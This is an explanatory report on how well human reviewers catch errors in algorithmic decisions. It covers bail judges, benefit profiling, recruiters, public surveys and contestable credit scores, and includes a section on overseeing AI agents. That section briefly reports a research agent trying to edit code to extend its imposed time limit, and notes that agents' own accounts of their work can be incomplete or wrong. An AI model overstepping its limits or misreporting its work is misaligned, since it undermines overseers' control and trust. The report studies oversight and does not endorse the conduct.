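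Instead of overriding the software, some caseworkers chose questionnaire answers that would produce the profile they wanted. These cases appeared in the statistics as agreement, so the true rate of disagreement must have been higher than the official one, though it is hard to know by how much.

The ministry's choices probably affected more people than the caseworkers' corrections did. Its internal documents show that it tuned the formula to put about 60 per cent of unemployed people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others. It later changed these targets to 70 per cent and 15 per cent, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10 per cent of all unemployed people. The real shares could be very different from either set of targets. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, gives 2 per cent for profile I, 65 per cent for profile II and 33 per cent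 for profile III.

The law required help that suited each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that the ministry did no statistical analysis to make the profiles reflect those needs. A caseworker could move a person to another profile but not change the targets. Without a standard for the right profile, nobody can work out how many of the accepted results were wrong.

### Two offices with the same override rate

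Two offices can report the same override rate and still differ widely in how many wrong decisions they make. Suppose reviewers at two benefit offices override 4 per cent of the software's decisions. In Northtown, the software is wrong in 4 cases out of 100. Reviewers there correct 3.6 errors per 100 decisions and introduce 0.4 new ones, which leaves 0.8 wrong decisions. In Southtown, the software is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and reviewers pick their overrides at random. They correct 0.8 errors per 100 decisions and introduce 3.2, which leaves 22.4 wrong decisions.

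The override rate is more useful if somebody has independently checked a sample of the software's decisions. If the sample shows that 20 per cent of decisions were wrong and reviewers overrode only 4 per cent, they corrected at most a fifth of the errors. The sample can also reveal excessive overriding. If 5 per cent of decisions were wrong and reviewers reversed 30 per cent, at least 25 of every 30 reversals were mistakes.

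### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Checking a sample is much harder when the decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. A bail judge in the United States decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial, and no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem in a study of 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city between October 2016 and March 2020.

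An algorithm rated each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of failing to appear in court, and again for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for everyone with a 6 on the new-arrest scale, about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges had usually decided beforehand from a written report.

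Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, using the misconduct rate, which is the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again. For a judge who released 83 per cent of defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had instead released the 83 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge could therefore do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not by being more or less lenient.

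The researchers still had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Depending on what one assumes about them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate misconduct for everyone below that score, including those some judges had detained.

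On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random.

The court could not have identified the better judges from its override statistics, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges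 also gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address.

The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the US economics research organisation NBER of its working paper. After a weaker judge heard the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges showed no such drop.

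The researchers could estimate how many good judges there were more reliably than they could identify them. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the results for individual judges were generally too imprecise. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override would therefore have trouble choosing them, as would a bank with three loan officers.

These findings may not apply to reviewers who have better information. The judges typically asked the defendant no questions, and the public defenders gave them only cursory information. The comparison also depends on the judges having a single aim, and the law in this city required them to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. But in a benefit office with several legitimate aims, an override that looks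 like a mistake by one measure might be justified by another.

Angelova and colleagues cite mixed findings from other occupations. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse recruits, and most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

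### Pressure can change the override rate

Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. An official who saw only the falling override rate might have thought that the judges had learned to trust the algorithm.

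The recommendation itself matters as well as the risk score behind it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change how much judges stand to lose from certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases somebody on an algorithm's advice has a ready defence if the person commits a crime. If so, the recommendation would shift the judge's threshold for release without making the judge any better at predicting who will reoffend.

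### Recruiters and the balance between women and men

In a study at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters improved on the software's results, as measured by fairness rather than accuracy. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that the recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI system recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list or skip it, and then search the database themselves. They skipped the list for 37 per cent of jobs.

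Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. If recruiters contacted 6 per cent of the women in the database and 8 per cent of the men, the ratio would be 0.75. For the AI, they counted its highest-ranked candidates for each job as selected, up to the number the recruiter contacted.

| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, all jobs | 0.70 |
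| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – found in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

People and AI together therefore produced the most balanced lists. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations improved the recruiters' own searches. But the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. Among the occupations most dominated by one gender, the ratio ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care, so a different mix of jobs could produce a different ratio.

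The AI's own figures suggest this happened. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters used the list, compared with 0.70 on all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they skipped it. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted. The gap between recruiters with and without the AI's list was only 0.04, so much of it may come from the choice of jobs.

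The evidence that recruiters corrected the AI's imbalance is stronger, because it compares selections for the same jobs. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among its top candidates and 0.79 among the people they chose from it. More attention may have helped, since in both groups of jobs the candidates recruiters contacted were more balanced than those whose details they only opened. It may also have helped that Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants kept favouring their own nationality when nationality was hidden from the model but not from them.

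It is less clear that a ratio closer to 1 means better decisions. The calculation compares all the women and men with CVs online, whether or not they were qualified for the job. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, but it does know which candidates responded positively. This had almost no relationship with the gender ratio, so recruiters at least didn't seem to be contacting less interested candidates for the sake of balance. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result.

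Unlike the bail judges, the recruiters differed little from one another. Only 2.7 per cent of the variation in gender balance came from differences between recruiters. Kaya and Bogers think the shared search software may explain this. If so, an employer in a similar position might gain more from improving the search screen than from looking for exceptional recruiters.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

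Reviewers who work with software for years may become worse at doing the job without it. An employer can detect this only by looking at their unaided work, since a good result with the software could be due to either the reviewer or the software. The Jobindex records allow a limited test. On jobs where recruiters skipped the AI's list, the gender ratio rose slightly over the 27 months, although the rise could be due to chance. There is no sign of a decline, but gender balance is only one part of a recruiter's work. These recruiters also kept searching for candidates themselves even when they used the list, which gave them practice that a loan officer who only confirms refusals doesn't get.

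A skilled reviewer may also stop trying. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". Better incentives may help a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, but one who has forgotten how to assess a loan needs practice. To find out which problem it has, an employer could occasionally give experienced staff files without the software's output and compare the results with their earlier work. If they did well on those files but still missed errors when they could see the output, lost skill would be an unlikely cause.

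### AI agents that take many steps

A caseworker or bail judge reviews one recommendation at a time. An AI agent receives a goal, makes a plan and carries it out using other software, so it may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, about 18 per cent of its runs will contain at least one error.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, examines three ways of overseeing AI agents: auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering them before they start. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could do routine research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

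In one test, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. That fly was close to the group's average, so the answer passed the test, and the team discovered the shortcut only when it examined the agent's method. A bank's agent could make a similar mistake if it refused an application after treating one month of the applicant's account history as typical of the whole year. The refusal might look reasonable, and might even be right, but the same method would lead to wrong decisions about other applicants.

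Auditing every run this thoroughly takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about US presidents' birthplaces. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. If each of the 400 daily refusals at Maria's bank produced a log of that length, reading them all would take 200 hours a day. An agent's own account of its reasoning is shorter, but Passi and Singh warn that such accounts can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

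Live monitoring lets a person stop an error before it spreads, but leaves even less time to understand it. The laboratory's lead researcher relied on a few well-chosen checks. For a task about how flies walk, he looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. The check took little effort, but it could miss an error that shifted every label by one video frame, because the graph would still look plausible. For a loan agent, the check might show the name and address on each debt next to the applicant's own. That would expose the phone bill in Maria's file, but not a mistake in how the agent had added up her income.

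Steering means limiting what an agent may do and telling it how to do the task. The laboratory's team disagreed about how much to specify. With brief instructions, the agent had to supply more of the method and did slightly worse in a small trial. Detailed instructions cost more to run and required scientists to anticipate problems and work out much of the method in advance, which reduced the benefit of delegating. Limits don't always hold. Passi and Singh describe an earlier case in which the company Sakana AI gave its research agent a time limit for experiments, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend it.

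Passi and Singh conclude that users can't carry this responsibility alone. They want the companies that build agents to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also recommend that organisations using agents decide in advance who may halt one, withdraw its access or order it to repeat the work, and give those people enough time and training. These recommendations closely match the conditions of knowledge and causal power that Sterz and colleagues set for any overseer. The evidence behind them comes from interviews and from observing one laboratory, so it helps explain how oversight fails but can't show how often it does.

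Many agents ask the user's permission before they take important actions. Passi and Singh do not report how often users agree, and an approval rate would be as ambiguous as an override rate. A user who approves 98 per cent of requests may have a reliable agent, or may have stopped reading the requests. The request may also come too late for the user to see the mistake. If a bank's agent asked a loan officer for permission to e-mail Maria a refusal, the officer would be approving an e-mail, but the agent would have made the mistake several steps earlier, when it accepted another woman's phone bill as Maria's.

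## Surveys and interviews with the people affected

Maria Keller can ask for a person to reconsider her refusal only if she knows she is allowed to. In a Dutch survey, 37 per cent of respondents did not know they have a right to human intervention when a computer makes an important decision about them, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication. The research firm Invior ran the survey in April 2025 for the Dutch data protection authority, which published the results a year later.

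### Who knows about the right

Invior invited 10,000 members of its online citizens' panel, and 1,480 completed the questionnaire. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. People who join a panel and finish a questionnaire about algorithms probably know more about the subject than others do, so awareness in the whole population may be lower.

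Some of those who recognised the real right may also have guessed, because it sounded plausible. Invior included an invented right in its list, "not to be treated by a computer", and 37 per cent believed they had it. The invented right is a poor test of guessing, though, because it sounds a lot like Article 22 of the GDPR. Somebody who half remembered the article could easily have thought the right was real.

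More respondents knew about their other data rights. 89 per cent knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data, and 81 per cent knew they could have it corrected or deleted. A Dutch applicant in Maria's position is therefore more likely to know that she can have the phone bill removed than that she can ask a person to review her refusal.

Digital skill did not help, as 40 per cent of those who rated their own skills highest thought they had no right to human oversight. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on an online survey of 5,154 US adults in summer 2026, suggests a similar gap, as using AI appears to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

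People must also suspect that software was involved. Invior asked respondents how likely it was that algorithms processing personal data had caused each of six situations. Eighty-seven per cent thought this likely for advertisements that follow someone online after a visit to a shopping site, but only 39 per cent did for repeated job rejections and 36 per cent for a social housing applicant who is never invited to a viewing.

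The housing example came from the real case of a man called Jason, who requested his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage of selection. Until then, he had received no invitations and had no decision to contest.

### Why people do not complain

Nineteen per cent of the Dutch respondents said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain why. Their examples included job rejections, refused loans, blocked accounts and unjustified fines. People may have made some of these decisions, since the question was about missing explanations, although PPC Land calls them automated. Of the respondents who reported such a decision, 44 per cent complained to the organisation, 5 per cent contacted the data protection authority, and 39 per cent did not complain at all.

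Among those who did not complain, 31 per cent did not know they could and 27 per cent did not know where or how. Another 20 per cent thought the matter was not serious enough, and 18 per cent saw no point. These figures come from only about 110 people, so each could easily be off by seven or eight points. In focus groups with 21 residents, participants said they would not know where to start and doubted anyone would believe them.

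Appeals are an efficient way to find errors only if people with good cases are more likely to appeal than people with bad ones, and not knowing that a complaints desk exists stops both groups. Mentioning the desk in the refusal e-mail would help. It would do less for the people who saw no point in complaining, and some of them may have been right.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) looked at these obstacles more closely in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*. In July and August 2023, they interviewed 21 people who let their homes to holidaymakers, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each received a mock letter in which their own city said it had found, with the help of an AI system, that their home was an illegal holiday let. The city warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. Amsterdam had designed such a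 system but had not put it into use.

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers gave them a list of factors with scores, such as 3.87 for the street and 2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. "Don't give me these numbers," one said. They wanted to know which rule they had broken, so they could work out whether the mistake was theirs or the city's.

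Participants thought it would be hardest to defend themselves if they had never let the home, because it is difficult to prove that no guests ever stayed, while an owner with a permit can produce it. Many objected to having to prove their innocence and to the effort of making sense of the information. A few wanted compensation for their time if the system turned out to be wrong. Whether they would seek legal advice depended on what it required of them and on the size of the fine.

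Nine of the 21 participants were renting out a home outside their native country. Participants thought a reviewer had an advantage over anyone who knew little about AI or how the local administration worked, and many asked for an independent third party who could ask questions for them. Language also affected whether they preferred to phone, write or meet.

Some participants wanted to act together with others in the same position. One would not try to discredit the AI system if nobody else they knew had received a letter, but could imagine forming a consortium if several people had. A group has more reason than one person to consider everyone who would benefit from an appeal, and by comparing letters its members may notice a repeated error that no single recipient could see.

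Another participant suggested that the city contact owners to discuss its reasons before sending a warning. Maria's bank could do the same by asking her about the phone bill before it refused her. It could automate the question, although somebody would have to read the answers. The reviewer would then have her evidence while the decision was still open, and she would not need to know about any right to complain.

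These participants were probably better able to defend themselves than most people. The researchers recruited them partly through personal contacts and posters at their university, and 13 of the 21 had a background in computer science, engineering or law. A benefit claimant who struggles with official letters would need more help. Neither study reported fear of reprisals as a reason, but it could matter more to a worker complaining about an employer than to a homeowner complaining about a city.

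### What people ask for

Most of the 2,122 US adults surveyed by Johns Hopkins University wanted a legal right to deal with a person. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that 73 per cent wanted this right in government services, 76 per cent in legal proceedings, and 79 per cent both in medical care and when an AI "decides against you". Support crossed party lines and included people who use AI every day. The article doesn't give the exact questions, so it isn't clear whether respondents had in mind a reviewer who could overturn a decision or just somebody to talk to.

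Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March. Interviewers asked what people would prefer to rely on if it were proven that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a human. 81 per cent chose both the AI and a human, 14 per cent chose a human alone and 3 per cent chose the AI alone.

That preference seems at odds with the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which adding a person to a better-performing AI usually made the results worse. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interprets the answers as a sign of distrust in AI, but respondents may just have assumed that two opinions are better than one. They were told that the AI was more accurate than a human, but not whether it was also more accurate than the two together. The question also left out cost and waiting time.

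### What people find fair

Experiments can separate the effect of a human check from the effects of an explanation or an appeal. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues told 267 online participants about Kim, whose loan application a bank had refused. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked decisions in which the software had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the outcome. Participants then rated different aspects of fairness from −3 to +3.

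Explanations made the bank's information seem fairer, and a chance to contest the decision made its procedure seem fairer. The human check didn't make either seem fairer, and if anything, participants thought it made the process slightly less consistent and more open to bias. Participants gave the procedure more weight than the information when they judged overall fairness.

One of the seven questions on procedure was about whether the decision could be corrected, so offering an appeal raised the procedure score partly by definition. That rating rose most. Ratings of Kim's voice in the process also rose but stayed below zero.

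| What Kim could do | Kim had a voice | Kim had influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information, with the same system or employee reconsidering | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Have a new person decide on the original information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Participants rated the two kinds of appeal about equally fair, but they would be very different for Maria. In the first, she could tell the bank that the phone bill isn't hers, though software might not be able to use that information. In the second, a new reviewer would see the same false bill and might well refuse her again.

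A later experiment did find an effect of human involvement. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 online participants from richer countries about a city looking for illegal holiday lets. In one version, an AI system decided who got a warning, and in the other, a civil servant decided after receiving the system's findings. Participants rated the version with the civil servant as more capable, kinder and more honest, and about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Its average kindness rating was still negative, at −0.49, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone.

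Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the person's role explains the difference between the two experiments. The bank employee checked only uncertain cases, whereas the civil servant decided every case. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because participants in the second experiment rated the decision-maker's character before fairness, which could have drawn their attention to the civil servant.

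If the role does explain the result, the most accurate arrangement may not be the one the public prefers. Agarwal and colleagues got the most accurate fact-checking by letting software decide the clear cases and people the doubtful ones. The loan experiment suggests that people give an organisation little credit for this kind of arrangement, and may prefer to have a person make every decision, even if that person makes more mistakes.

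Ratings also depend on what people think of the policy. In the holiday-let experiment, participants who agreed with the city's rules rated the decision-maker as more honest. If a benefit office surveyed claimants about its reviewers, the reviewers' ratings could therefore fall after a cut in benefits, even if the reviewers had not changed.

### Trust without correction

The participants in the second experiment trusted the arrangement more based only on its description, without being told how many of the AI's mistakes the civil servant corrected.

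*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, warns that trust in human oversight may be unwarranted. It describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI system to plan treatment, but only one has doctors review every plan. The article finds strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a person is involved, but only limited evidence that the person reduces the risk. Patients may assume that a doctor will catch errors, consider their circumstances, explain the diagnosis and take responsibility for it. But the doctor may not understand the system's output or have the authority to change it, and the patient usually can't tell.

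A satisfaction survey of people refused by a bank can show whether they were reassured to hear that a person had reviewed their application, but not whether the review reduced errors. Suppose two banks e-mail everyone they refuse to say that a member of staff has reviewed the application. Staff at one bank correct half of the wrong refusals, and staff at the other correct none. The people who are still refused get the same e-mail from both banks, so they can't tell which bank's review corrects errors and could give both the same score.

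Such reassurance could leave more errors in place if it discourages appeals. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of wrongly refused applicants appealed, leading to 300 corrections. If mentioning a human check reduced that share to 6 per cent, there would be only 180 corrections. The Delft experiments did not measure whether people complain less when they believe somebody has already checked the decision.

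### The value of being heard

A good reply to all this is that being heard matters to people whether or not it changes the result. Research on procedural justice, the fairness of a process rather than its outcome, began long before anyone worried about AI, and the loan experiment took its questions on procedure from it. Thibaut and Walker's work supplied the ideas of having a voice and influence over the outcome. Leventhal added criteria such as consistency, accuracy, lack of bias and a way to correct mistakes.

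Earlier studies that Yurrita and colleagues cite found that people with a strong influence over the process were more likely to accept an unfavourable outcome as fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people's behaviour towards public authorities depends heavily on how fair they think the procedures are. If he is right, procedures that people see as fair also benefit the authorities, because people who regard a decision as legitimate are more likely to comply and cooperate.

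Appeals therefore have a value that a hit rate does not measure. If most refusals are correct, as in the earlier example, most appeals should not lead to a loan, but applicants can still get an answer from somebody who has considered what they said. A lender or benefit office could reasonably decide that this is worth paying for.

But a hearing that helps people accept a correct refusal may also help them accept a wrong one. If a sympathetic employee rings Maria and listens but cannot change anything, she may feel better about the bank even though she still has no loan and the false bill is still on her record. The people interviewed about holiday lets wanted a reviewer who was empathetic and would also work with them towards a solution.

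## Technical studies: which explanations and records help someone challenge a decision

The holiday-let hosts who received a mock letter from their city had no use for its factor scores, because they could not tell from a score whether the city had made a mistake. Explanations have also done little to help reviewers catch errors. They may help an applicant more, since she knows facts about herself that the reviewer doesn't. But computer scientists have mostly worked on explanations that show how a model behaves, whereas Maria Keller needs a reason for the bank to reverse its refusal.

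### The smallest change that would reverse a refusal

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in 2017, partly to help people contest decisions.

Suppose the credit agency calculates Maria's score from just three features:

score = 680 − 90b − 3c + 10a

Here b is the number of unpaid bills on her record, c is her credit card debt in hundreds of euros, and a is the length of her credit history in years. Her record shows one unpaid bill, €3,000 of card debt and four years of history, so her score is 680 − 90 − 90 + 40, or 540, which is below the bank's cut-off of 600. To find the counterfactual, a program looks for new values b′, c′ and a′ that

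minimise |b′ − b| ÷ 0.5 + |c′ − c| ÷ 15 + |a′ − a| ÷ 3

subject to 680 − 90b′ − 3c′ + 10a′ > 600.

The divisors reflect how much each feature typically varies between applicants. Without them, the program would treat a €100 change in debt and a one-year change in credit history as the same size.

| Change | New score | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pay off just over €2,000 of card debt | just over 600 | 1.3 |
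| Remove the unpaid bill | 630 | 2.0 |
| Wait seven years | 610 | 2.3 |

Any combination of these changes is larger than the first change alone, so the bank would tell Maria that it would have granted the loan if she had owed about €2,000 less on her card. This explanation is true, but it draws her attention away from the one incorrect entry.

The program can't determine whose bill it is, and it ranks the card first only because of the divisors. If the agency had divided the change in unpaid bills by 1 instead of 0.5, removing the bill would have had a size of 1.0, and the explanation would have included it. The choice of divisor, which applicants don't see, can therefore determine whether an applicant learns about the item she could dispute.

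### Advice that people cannot follow, and models that change

Algorithmic recourse turns the counterfactual into advice, here to pay off €2,000 and apply again. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), good advice should change the applicant's actual situation as well as the decision, so that they get the loan and can repay it.

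Some advice is impossible to follow. Somebody who needs to borrow €8,000 may well not have €2,000 to spare. A program can leave features that nobody can change, such as age, out of its advice, but it has no information about what a particular applicant can afford. Other advice is easy to follow but improves only the score. If Maria paid off her card with money from a relative who expected it back, she would be no more likely to repay the bank.

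The agency may also retrain its model, or the bank may raise its cut-off from 600 to 620, during the ten months Maria needs to pay off €2,000 at €200 a month. The program finds the smallest sufficient change, so she would end up barely above 600, and a slightly stricter rule could mean another refusal. The bank could aim for 620 from the start, but she would then have to pay off about €2,700. That would take more than thirteen months, leaving more time for the model to change.

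Freiesleben and colleagues cite several studies on making recourse more robust. A bank could also solve much of the problem by promising the loan to any applicant who follows its advice within a year, provided nothing else in their record has become worse. The bank would then bear the risk of changing its own rules.

### What an odd explanation can prove

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that people like Maria, whose refusal was wrong, usually can't use the same explanations to overturn the decision. Many researchers have hoped that an applicant could do so by comparing the explanation with common sense and finding a contradiction.

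The argument depends on what counts as a wrong decision. Let x be the applicant's true data, p(x) the true probability that someone with those data will repay, and τ the lowest probability at which the bank will lend. The bank doesn't know x or p, so it uses the data on file, z, and a model's estimate of the repayment probability, q(z), and lends if q(z) > τ.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a loan refusal "normatively contestable" if the applicant would in fact have repaid. They call it "epistemically contestable" if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability of repayment given the applicant's true data, and τ is the bank's threshold for lending. The bank would then have lent if it had known the true data and probability. Showing that a refusal is contestable in either sense should persuade the bank by its own standards, since it wants to lend to people who repay and chose τ itself.

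The paper tests explanations on a well-known set of 1,000 German loan records. The model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but, according to the counterfactual explanation, would have approved 1,382. It makes no sense to refuse a loan but approve a slightly larger one, so the model must be wrong about at least one of these amounts. But the applicant can't tell which, and the refusal may be correct.

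A simplified example in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose an applicant's true probability of repayment is x, and the bank lends when its model's estimate is above 0.5. The model is faulty and estimates 2x whenever x is below 0.5. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly refused. A very similar applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is mistakenly given a loan. If the first applicant complained about the inconsistency, the bank should refuse them both.

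Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular methods. LIME approximates the model around one applicant with simple weights, and Anchors looks for a rule that is enough to determine the decision for similar applicants. When an explanation from either method contradicts common sense, it too shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near that applicant's case.

The proofs are convincing, but the German example probably makes such contradictions look more common than they are. It uses a decision tree that the researchers allowed to grow without limit and that was right only 68 per cent of the time. Since 70 per cent of the people in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. The paper may also understate the value of a contradiction, which can't justify reversing a decision but could be a good reason for a person to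 review the case.

Counterfactuals are more powerful when they show that a decision depended on a feature the law forbids it to use. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man who asked why software had refused him a loan. He learned he would have got it if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Because his complaint was about discrimination, he didn't need to show that he would have repaid the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, so their conclusion applies only to people who say the bank misjudged them.

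### Three kinds of evidence that could reverse a decision

For those people, the paper proposes evidence that equally good models give different answers, that the data are wrong, or that the model leaves out a fact that should change the result.

Models disagree because developers make some arbitrary choices when they train them, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Different choices would have produced a model that was just as accurate overall but treated some applicants differently. Suppose an agency trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so an agency that picks one at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of misjudging this applicant.

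A 70 to 30 split among the models in favour of refusal shows that the outcome depended partly on chance. That justifies a careful review, and perhaps a policy of approving people when the models are almost evenly divided, but it doesn't show that the bank should have lent. It also doesn't mean that this applicant's refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because the calculation concerns the agency's choice of a model before anybody knows what that model will decide. A correct refusal stays correct however many models disagree, and a 70 to 30 majority is, if anything, a reason to believe the refusal is correct.

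The agency also needs enough models. If 10 per cent of equally good models would approve an applicant, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten chosen at random will all refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues want agencies to draw the models at random and without regard to the individual applicant, because an agency could otherwise select models that support its decision.

Disagreement between models would not help Maria. Every model would receive the same false bill, so perhaps 98 out of 100 would refuse her, which would make the decision look unusually reliable. The paper's theorem on disagreement assumes that the data are correct.

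Maria has a much better ground for a challenge if the data are wrong. One error the paper mentions is a public record that belongs to a different person with the same name. If Maria proves that the bill isn't hers, b falls from 1 to 0 and her score rises from 540 to 630. The bank can't easily dismiss this result, because it comes from the scoring model the bank relies on.

Correcting an error does not always raise the score enough to change the decision. If the agency had recorded her card debt as €3,000 when she owed €2,000, correcting it would raise her score to only 570. An applicant therefore needs to see the data and to find out what score the corrected data would produce. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access.

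Suppose the bill really was Maria's. She might still show that she withheld payment because the company charged her for a cancelled contract, and that she has €10,000 in savings at another bank. The formula doesn't use either fact, so the score is correct for the inputs it does use. She would argue that a decision should take account of all the available evidence, which philosophers call the principle of total evidence.

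The paper proves that extra information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender knows the true probabilities both with and without it. Real reviewers don't know these probabilities. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm, even though they had information it lacked. Applicants also choose which facts to send. Maria might mention her savings but not the €15,000 she owes her brother, so a reviewer would have to ask about other debts before changing the decision.

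| Evidence | Who has it | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree | The agency, if it has trained several | A duty on the agency to report the split |
| A value is wrong | The agency has the entry, and the applicant knows that it is false | A copy of the data, proof of the error and a new score |
| A relevant fact is missing | The applicant | A reviewer who may depart from the score |

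The agency can report disagreement without much extra work for each applicant, because it trains the extra models once and can then run every applicant through them automatically. But each of those models would also have to meet the agency's standards for fairness, and an agency has little reason to publish doubts about its own scores. The approach also assumes that the bank wants to correct its mistakes. If a wrongly refused loan would have earned the bank €300 and a proper investigation costs €400, the bank may prefer to leave the mistake uncorrected. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their account works best when both sides want an accurate decision, and leave open who should mediate when they don't.

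### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a company must explain

The law already gives applicants some of this evidence. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, notes that the customer's credit score was in fact good.

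The customer asked how the agency had assessed her. According to datenrecht.ch, the agency replied that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this answer was not enough for the customer to understand the score. Another Austrian court then had to enforce that decision and asked the Court of Justice what information the agency had to give her.

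On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation, and datenrecht.ch reports that a detailed account of every step is not sufficient either. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

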